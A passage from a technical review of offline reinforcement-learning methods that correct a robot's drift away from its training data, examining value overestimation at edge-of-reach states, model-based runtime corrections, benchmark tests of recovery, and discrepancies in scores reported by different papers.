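Sims and colleagues reproduced this with a point that moves on a plane by exactly the chosen action. The runs started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The values grew without limit, and the final policy did not depend on the reward. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

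Exaggerated rewards in the learned model can't explain the same growth in the benchmark tasks. The simulated rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to produce such values, but they stayed below 10.

RAVL deals with the problem by training several $Q$-networks and using the lowest of their estimates in the update. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest one is conservative there. Sims and colleagues argue that the uncertainty penalties in older methods mostly work by accident, because the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models also tend to differ far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are likely to be.

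MOBILE's collapse under the true dynamics shows that training can fail without any model error, but not that the learned model's errors were harmless. The true dynamics leave no uncertainty to penalise, so the swap removes the penalty along with the errors. RAVL gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps its safeguard in both conditions. Perfect dynamics raised its average over all nine datasets only from 93.8 to 96.0, so model error seems to reduce performance only slightly on these datasets, at least for short runs from recorded states. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on the main benchmarks, and they treat model error as a separate problem that could matter more elsewhere.

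Their result casts doubt on some explanations of failure. For instance, when Fang and colleagues removed their penalty, scores dropped, and they blamed exploited prediction errors. But untrained values at the ends of their simulated runs could have caused some of the drop.

SDC, SCAS and DASP avoid this problem because they train $Q$ on recorded transitions, not on model-generated states. A method that extended them to several steps and used $Q$ to judge the final predicted state could bring the problem back, and could then do badly even in the real simulator and with sensible recovery targets.

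### Planning corrections while the robot operates

Recent methods keep the dynamics model after training and use it to correct a policy as it runs. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this for robot arms that work from camera images. It trains a diffusion policy on expert demonstrations alone. The policy starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of actions.

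An encoder turns each image into a code $z$. The distance to the nearest code from the demonstrations, $z^{\text{NN}}$, measures how unfamiliar the current view is:

$$\delta(z)=\lVert z-z^{\text{NN}}\rVert^2$$

While $\delta$ is below a threshold, the robot follows its policy. Above the threshold, the dynamics model predicts the code that a candidate action sequence would lead to, and the algorithm uses the slope of $\delta$ at that prediction to adjust the actions during the last 10 of 100 refinement steps. The model predicts this code directly from the whole sequence, so it doesn't take its own predictions as input. In the simulated tasks, the robot carries out 8 or 15 actions and then observes the scene again.

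The dynamics model also trains on data that isn't used to train the policy. Sun and Song saved unfinished versions of the policy during its training and recorded each one attempting the task, whether or not it succeeded. This gave 150 to 270 extra runs per simulated task, and 200 in total for a set of ten language-guided tasks. The recordings show what happens after the kinds of mistakes the finished policy is likely to make.

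On two simulated tasks, they compared this with other ways of collecting extra data. In Tool-Hang, the robot has to insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. These are the success rates:

| Data for the dynamics model, besides demonstrations | Tool-Hang | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, policy alone | 27% | 68% |
| Demonstrations with added noise | 30% | 73% |
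| A trained policy with random noise on its actions | 30% | 71% |
| Runs of unfinished policies | 39% | 85% |

The noisy data helped much less than the runs of unfinished policies. Adding more of these runs also improved performance on Tool-Hang, up to about 300 runs. Both results suggest that the correction depends heavily on having seen realistic deviations.

The way the algorithm searches for an action also affected success. When Sun and Song adjusted actions using only the model's gradients, without the policy's refinement process to keep the actions plausible, the success rate on Tool-Hang was 26 per cent, about the same as with no correction. They suggest that the search left the region where the model is reliable. SDC and SCAS also follow their models' gradients at perturbed states, but their training includes other terms that constrain the policy.

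On a real robot that threads a belt around two pulleys, the correction raised the success rate from 55 to 75 per cent, with 40 trials per condition. The dynamics model had trained on 400 extra runs with varied starting positions. Sun and Song say that their method corrects only short-term, local deviations. If they set the threshold too low, the robot could get stuck while inserting the hook, because the correction held it near familiar views instead of letting it continue the task.

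In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to return the robot to states from which its existing policy can finish the task, whether or not those are the nearest states in the data. They train a value function on runs of the policy to estimate how close it is to completing the task. When the estimate indicates a loss of progress, a planner tries out action sequences in a learned model, picks the one with the best predicted values, carries out its first few actions and returns control to the policy.

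Their main test used ten simulated tabletop tasks with shifted starting positions. For each task, the model trained on 200 runs of the policy under the same kind of shifts, and on 53 minutes of human-controlled movement across all the tasks. Its training also included predicting from its own outputs for up to 16 steps. Over 3,000 trials, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. It prevented 369 failures but caused 102 in runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Those 102 were about three in ten of the roughly 350 runs in which it intervened when no help was needed.

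Crosby and colleagues report that prediction errors compound over the planned steps and that the planner can exploit them. In one task, the model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Drawing candidate actions from patterns in the recorded actions, instead of from generic smooth noise, raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on four of the tasks. Having the robot observe the scene and replan after two actions instead of five did not help. The success rate was 1.3 points lower, which could be chance.

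Crosby and colleagues also tried a controller trained to keep the robot in states from which it can still reach the goal. In the hardest task, the controller rescued 7 runs and spoiled 80. They explain that such a controller gives little guidance once the robot has lost progress.

Both projects recorded a policy's mistakes in the real environment or its simulator before using a model to correct them. An offline algorithm has a fixed dataset, which contains comparable recordings only if the behaviour policy happened to make similar mistakes. Even with such recordings, the planner often failed when a real robot arm had to open a lunchbox. It intervened in 34 of 50 trials, and the robot completed the task in 14 of those 34.

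## What tests of recovery show

A direct test of state correction would put a robot in a state outside its training data and record whether it returns. Most published tests record reward instead. A robot that keeps earning reward after a disturbance may have returned to the data, but its policy may also happen to work in the new state, or the disturbance may never have taken it far from the data.

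### Starting outside the data

Zhang and colleagues tested SDC in a GridWorld, the small two-dimensional maze in which they also varied the noise. The agent starts at a vertical position of at most 0.8 in the training data and between 0.8 and 0.9 in the test, so the size of the deviation is known, which is unusual for these tests. They present the results as evidence that widely used offline methods drift away from the data and that SDC has an advantage. But the test is easy for a dynamics model. If a move has the same effect just above 0.8 as just below it, a model that is accurate on the training data will be accurate here too.

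Mao and colleagues tested much larger deviations in a D4RL task where a point robot crosses a 3-by-5 map to a goal at (2, 3). They deleted every transition with a state in the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5), a quarter of the map, and started the test runs at random points inside it. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave the rectangle and had a normalised score of 572. Implicit Q-Learning, an offline method that never evaluates unrecorded actions, took 37.7 steps and scored 335.

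Some of these starts are almost 1.5 units from the nearest remaining data, hundreds of times as far as SCAS's training noise moves a state. The policy must have generalised, either from small corrections near the edge of the region or from ordinary travel towards the goal. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the goal lies outside the region and any agent that heads straight for it will leave the region. For example, an agent at (1.4, 0.5) reaches the data after 0.1 units if it moves right and after about 0.43 if it moves straight towards the goal. The direction of its first steps would show which behaviour it had learned, but the average number of steps does not. A point robot also probably moves by the same rules all over the map, which makes the test easy for the dynamics model.

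Jiang and colleagues ran a test that counts recoveries. They produced unfamiliar starting states with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes artificial samples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. They then started the robots in these states. The comparison is with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which doesn't train the policy to return:

| Robot | CQL, recovered | OSR, recovered | CQL, score | OSR, score |
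|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 33.8% | 69.9% | 20.4 | 40.1 |
| Hopper | 39.1% | 88.8% | 36.5 | 72.0 |
| Walker2d | 12.6% | 32.4% | 13.1 | 43.3 |

OSR recovers at least twice as often as CQL on every robot, although it still fails about two times in three on Walker2d. This is good evidence that OSR helps from difficult starts, but it is less clear how unfamiliar those starts are. The generator learns to make states that resemble recorded ones, which pulls them towards the data, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how far from the data they end up. A second term is supposed to favour states where the behaviour policy's entropy is highest, but as printed it makes the generator minimise that entropy. They also don't define what counts as a recovery.

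### Disturbing a robot in motion

The best-known test of OSR disturbs a robot while it runs. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on the medium-expert datasets and inserted 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions during the test. These are the scores under the largest disturbance, with the loss relative to undisturbed runs:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 54.4 (−51.0%) | 42.1 (−32.5%) | 52.0 (−47.3%) |
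| SDC | 89.2 (−20.9%) | 83.3 (−17.8%) | 95.6 (−9.2%) |
| OSR | 106.1 (−6.2%) | 91.7 (−3.2%) | 110.1 (−3.7%) |
| OSR-v | 105.6 (−6.7%) | 79.8 (−19.5%) | 106.7 (−5.5%) |

All three correction methods lose less than CQL, and OSR loses the least. Its advantage over SDC depends on the size of the disturbance. After 5 or 10 random steps, SDC still scores higher than OSR on HalfCheetah and slightly higher on Hopper.

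It is unclear how far the random actions moved the robots from the data. Jiang and colleagues describe these actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001. Adding this noise to the policy's actions would change each torque by about a thousandth of its maximum, and 20 such steps could hardly halve a score. If the noise replaced the policy's actions, the motors were almost off for 20 steps, and a hopper could well fall. The figure could also be a misprint.

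The percentages also need care, because the undisturbed scores come from the paper's main results, and Jiang and colleagues took some of those for competing methods from other publications. A policy they trained themselves may have scored lower than the published figure even before anyone disturbed it. The results for CQL on Walker2d hint at this. Its score after five random steps is 81.1, compared with 98.7 undisturbed, but doubling the disturbance lowers it only to 77.4. (The paper gives the first loss as 47.3 per cent. The scores imply 17.8, and 47.3 is the figure for the largest disturbance.)

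An appendix compares OSR with RORL, an offline method that trains for smoothness, so that small changes in the state have little effect on its output. RORL is a useful control for general robustness because it does not steer the robot back to the data. Under the largest disturbance, RORL lost 48 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah, while OSR lost 3.2 per cent. RORL lost 45 and 59 per cent on the other two robots, though the paper seems to have swapped their labels. Smoothness alone evidently did not prevent these losses, which is the strongest evidence from the disturbed runs that OSR does more than provide smoothness.

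Another comparison in the same appendix is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Jiang and colleagues gave OSR ten $Q$-networks, trained it and RORL with larger noise, and tested both in adversarial environments taken from the work on RORL. Mao and colleagues say that line of work deals with noisy observations, such as sensor errors. When a sensor is wrong, the robot's actual state is still within the data, so at first there is nothing to recover from. OSR still did slightly better, averaging 72.1 over the nine tests compared with RORL's 68.7. Some of what OSR gains from its training must therefore be general robustness.

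Even with OSR, the Walker2d robot did not recover after 100 random steps. Jiang and colleagues explain that neither SDC nor OSR can bring a robot back from a state far outside the dataset, because the data contains no information about how to return from there. They claim success only for states about as close to the data as those the training noise produces. The number of random steps is a poor measure of that distance, since twenty steps might leave one robot near recorded states and make another fall.

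Jiang, Jiang and Tan use the same benchmark to test whether DASP recovers, so the doubts about the disturbance also apply to their test.

Mao and colleagues disturbed their robots by adding Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the actions, 500 times the magnitude reported for OSR's tests, and varied the number of noisy steps. They compared SCAS with SDC, CQL and TD3+BC, which combines value maximisation with imitation of the recorded actions. They did not include OSR. SCAS scored highest at every level of disturbance, and its score fell the least. The smaller drop is more informative than the higher score, since SCAS often scores higher without any disturbance.

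Noise added to a robot's actions, unlike a shove from outside, can take the robot only to states that its own motors can produce. The dataset may already contain some of those states, especially if it includes data from early in a policy's training. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report how far their disturbed robots were from the data, so both tests could include many runs in which the robot never left the states the data covers.

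### Varying the accuracy of the model

The tests described so far keep the dynamics model fixed, so they can't show how much recovery depends on its accuracy. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Mao and colleagues varied the model by running SCAS with copies of its dynamics network saved during training. They trained policies from five random seeds with each copy and recorded the return and the copy's training loss. The return rose as the model trained longer, then levelled off at a high value.

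This is useful evidence because the experiment varies only the model. If the correction term worked just by adding noise to the training states, a barely trained model should have done as well as a good one. It did worse, so SCAS evidently uses what its model has learned. The training loss is also relevant because the small training noise keeps the perturbed states close to recorded ones. A model with a lower loss will probably predict better there too, as long as the policy's actions are also near the recorded ones.

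But a disturbed robot can end up much further away, and there the training loss can even be misleading. On the line with the slippery floor, suppose the model predicts a next position of $s+ba$, and training gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1, the right value for positions 0 to 1. If all recorded actions are 0.5 or −0.5, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s+ba-(s+a))^2\big]=0.25\,(1-b)^2$$

At position 1.4, where actions have half their usual effect, the model's error for an action of −0.5 is $0.5\,|b-0.5|$. The two change as follows:

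| $b$ | Training loss | Error at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second half of training, the loss falls to zero while the error at 1.4 grows from zero to 0.25. An agent that relied on the half-trained model would return from 1.4 to exactly 0.9, but with the fully trained model it would reach only 1.15. A real network may behave better than this, but its training loss would look the same either way. The training loss wouldn't even reveal ordinary overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training samples but not on new ones. Detecting that would require held-out transitions.

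The experiment also doesn't show why a poor model lowers the return. SCAS uses its model both to train the policy to move from perturbed states back toward the data and to keep it from choosing unrecorded actions at recorded states. SDC and OSR use CQL for the second purpose. When Mao and colleagues removed the correction term from SCAS altogether, the value estimates diverged and the policy performed badly. A barely trained model could cause the same failure, with the policy choosing bad actions in familiar states before it needs to recover.

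One could separate the two purposes by always using the fully trained model at recorded states and the early copies only at perturbed ones. Any remaining drop in return would then come from worse corrections. One could also disturb the robots during the test. Mao and colleagues describe no disturbance in this experiment, so the robots may have had little need to recover. If model accuracy matters for recovery in particular, a poor model should lower the return more in disturbed runs than in undisturbed ones.

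The levelling off of the return is also ambiguous. The model may have become accurate enough for its purpose, further training may have improved its predictions only for recorded transitions, or the policy may have come close to the best score the dataset allows. The plateau therefore does not show that the model had become accurate away from the data.

### Scores on undisturbed runs

Most published results are normalised scores on the standard benchmark, which does not involve pushing the robot. Mao and colleagues reran SDC and OSR, so the methods can be compared within one table. Summed over twelve locomotion datasets, the scores are 708.9 for CQL, 714.6 for SDC, 606.7 for OSR and 810.1 for SCAS. SDC and OSR both contain CQL, so in this comparison SDC's correction adds less than half a point per dataset on average, and OSR's lowers the score by more than eight. SDC's gain over CQL is larger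 in AntMaze, where SDC totals 289.2 over six mazes and CQL totals 218.

SCAS leads CQL by about 101 points in total across the twelve locomotion datasets, but 90 of those points come from the four Hopper datasets, and its lead on the other eight averages little more than a point. SCAS uses the same settings for every dataset, whereas Mao and colleagues tuned SDC and OSR for each one, so tuning doesn't explain SCAS's lead.

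Adding SCAS's correction term to other offline methods raised their total scores over nine datasets, from 678.4 to 755.5 for CQL, from 692.4 to 730.3 for Implicit Q-Learning and from 677.4 to 693.2 for TD3+BC. The researchers suggest that state correction may be responsible, but the term's preference for valuable states could also improve a policy that never leaves the data.

A plot in the same paper more directly supports one part of the claim, that SCAS stays near the data. Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states from each of several HalfCheetah policies and plotted them with states from the dataset. The states SCAS visited lie almost entirely among the recorded ones, while CQL and TD3+BC often reach unfamiliar states with very low value. These runs were undisturbed, so the plot doesn't show that SCAS can return to the data after leaving it. It also can't show how far outside the data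 a state was, because it was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and tries to keep neighbours together but does not preserve distances.

Some results count against the methods. Zhang and colleagues mixed expert recordings with those of a random policy to test what happens when good data is scarce. On one Walker2d mixture, SDC scored 65.9 and CQL scored 81.5. SDC may have trained the walker to return to the random policy's stumbles, since it doesn't favour the better targets. This explanation is untested, and a single mixture is weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with one million samples, of which 50 to 90 per cent were random. OSR's score fell less than those of SDC and CQL in most cases. Both experiments vary the quality of the data, but neither measures whether the robots left the data.

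### Papers that report different scores

The same method can have very different scores in different papers. These are the figures for the medium-replay datasets of two robots, where the last row uses the version of OSR with ten $Q$-networks:

| Reported by | Hopper: CQL | Hopper: SDC | Hopper: OSR | Walker2d: CQL | Walker2d: SDC | Walker2d: OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 48.6 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 87.9 |
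| Mao and colleagues | 88.7 | 94.8 | 42.1 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Jiang, Jiang and Tan | 88.7 | 48.2 | 103.1 | 81.8 | 30.3 | 93.8 |

On Hopper, OSR scores twice as much as SDC in the first row and less than half as much in the second.

The most likely cause of the difference in SDC's scores is an older version of the data or software. D4RL has several versions that use the same dataset names. Jiang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both label their locomotion results as version 2, but Jiang and colleagues copied some of the competitors' scores from earlier papers, including the one that introduced SDC. CQL's scores differ between the first two rows in the same way as SDC's, on both robots, which suggests that something changed for both methods. Tuning could account for part of SDC's higher score, because Mao and colleagues wrote their own implementation of SDC and tried five strengths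 of its CQL penalty on each dataset. But tuning would not explain why CQL's scores, which they took from other papers, are also higher.

This affects the ranking of the methods, because OSR's lead over SDC depends largely on SDC's two medium-replay scores. Over all fifteen locomotion datasets in their paper, Jiang and colleagues report an average of 76.7 for OSR and 70.2 for SDC. Replacing only those two scores with the ones from the second row raises SDC's average to 76.5 and almost eliminates OSR's lead. This replacement is selective, since Mao and colleagues also report lower SDC scores than Jiang and colleagues on several other datasets.

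The difference for OSR is harder to explain. Both papers report using version 2 of the datasets, and Mao and colleagues say they ran the official code and tuned it for each dataset as the OSR paper specifies. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on Hopper, where the scores differ by 54.6 points and the standard deviation across training runs is 1.7 in one paper and 12.3 in the other. OSR's sensitivity to noise may be part of the reason. Its noise setting for Hopper is half the level at which training collapsed in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and they warn that too much noise can make some or all training runs fail. A small difference in software or state scaling might then account for the gap, but nobody has tested this.

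The third row combines figures from the other two. Jiang, Jiang and Tan give the same locomotion scores for SDC as the 2023 paper on OSR, but their CQL scores on both datasets match those Mao and colleagues report. SDC and CQL score about the same on Hopper within each of the earlier papers, but the combined figures make it look as if adding state correction to CQL nearly halves its score there.

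The AntMaze results have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues label their OSR results as version 0, while Mao and colleagues use version 2 for SCAS. Jiang, Jiang and Tan list these scores side by side, so part of the difference may come from the data.

### Measuring the correction itself

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues measure their model's error at perturbed states or relate the chance of recovery to the robot's distance from the data. The comparison of DASP's predictor with the true dynamics, described earlier, started from recorded states.

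A simulator makes the missing measurement fairly easy. Researchers can place the robot in a perturbed state $\hat s$, apply the policy's action $a=\pi(\hat s)$, and observe the true next state $f(\hat s,a)$. For a method with a forward model $M$ and a recovery target $s'$, the distance by which the robot misses its target satisfies

$$\lVert f(\hat s,a)-s'\rVert\le\lVert f(\hat s,a)-M(\hat s,a)\rVert+\lVert M(\hat s,a)-s'\rVert$$

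The first term on the right is the model error. The second is how far the model predicts the policy will miss the target, and it is the only term that training can reduce. If the robot misses by a lot while the second term is small, the model is inaccurate. If the second term is large, the target may be out of reach or the policy may not have trained enough. For OSR, one could apply the inverse model's action at $\hat s$ and measure how far the robot lands from the destination state given to the inverse model.

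The measurement should cover states at many distances from the data, including distances well beyond the training noise. At each one, the experiment would record the model error, then let the policy run and track the distance to the nearest recorded state:

$$d_t=\min_{s\in\mathcal D}\lVert W(s_t-s)\rVert$$

The matrix $W$ sets how much a degree of tilt counts relative to a unit of speed, and the results should not depend heavily on that choice.

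This distance would distinguish correction from general robustness. In the earlier example, a push leaves a walker in a faster gait that isn't in the training data. A robust policy might keep it walking and earning reward while $d_t$ stays high, whereas a policy that corrects the deviation would reduce $d_t$, even if it earned less reward at first. Both would count as successes on the disturbed benchmarks.

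A falling $d_t$ would still not prove that the dynamics model caused the recovery, because a stable body can drift back on its own and the goal may happen to lie in the direction of the data. To test the model's role, the experiment needs two more policies, trained on the same data with the same noise. One would imitate the recorded actions at perturbed states without any dynamics model. The other would use the real simulator in place of the learned model. If the method returns to the data more often than the imitating policy, its model contributes to the recovery. If the policy trained with the simulator returns from distances at which the method fails, model error limits the method at those distances.
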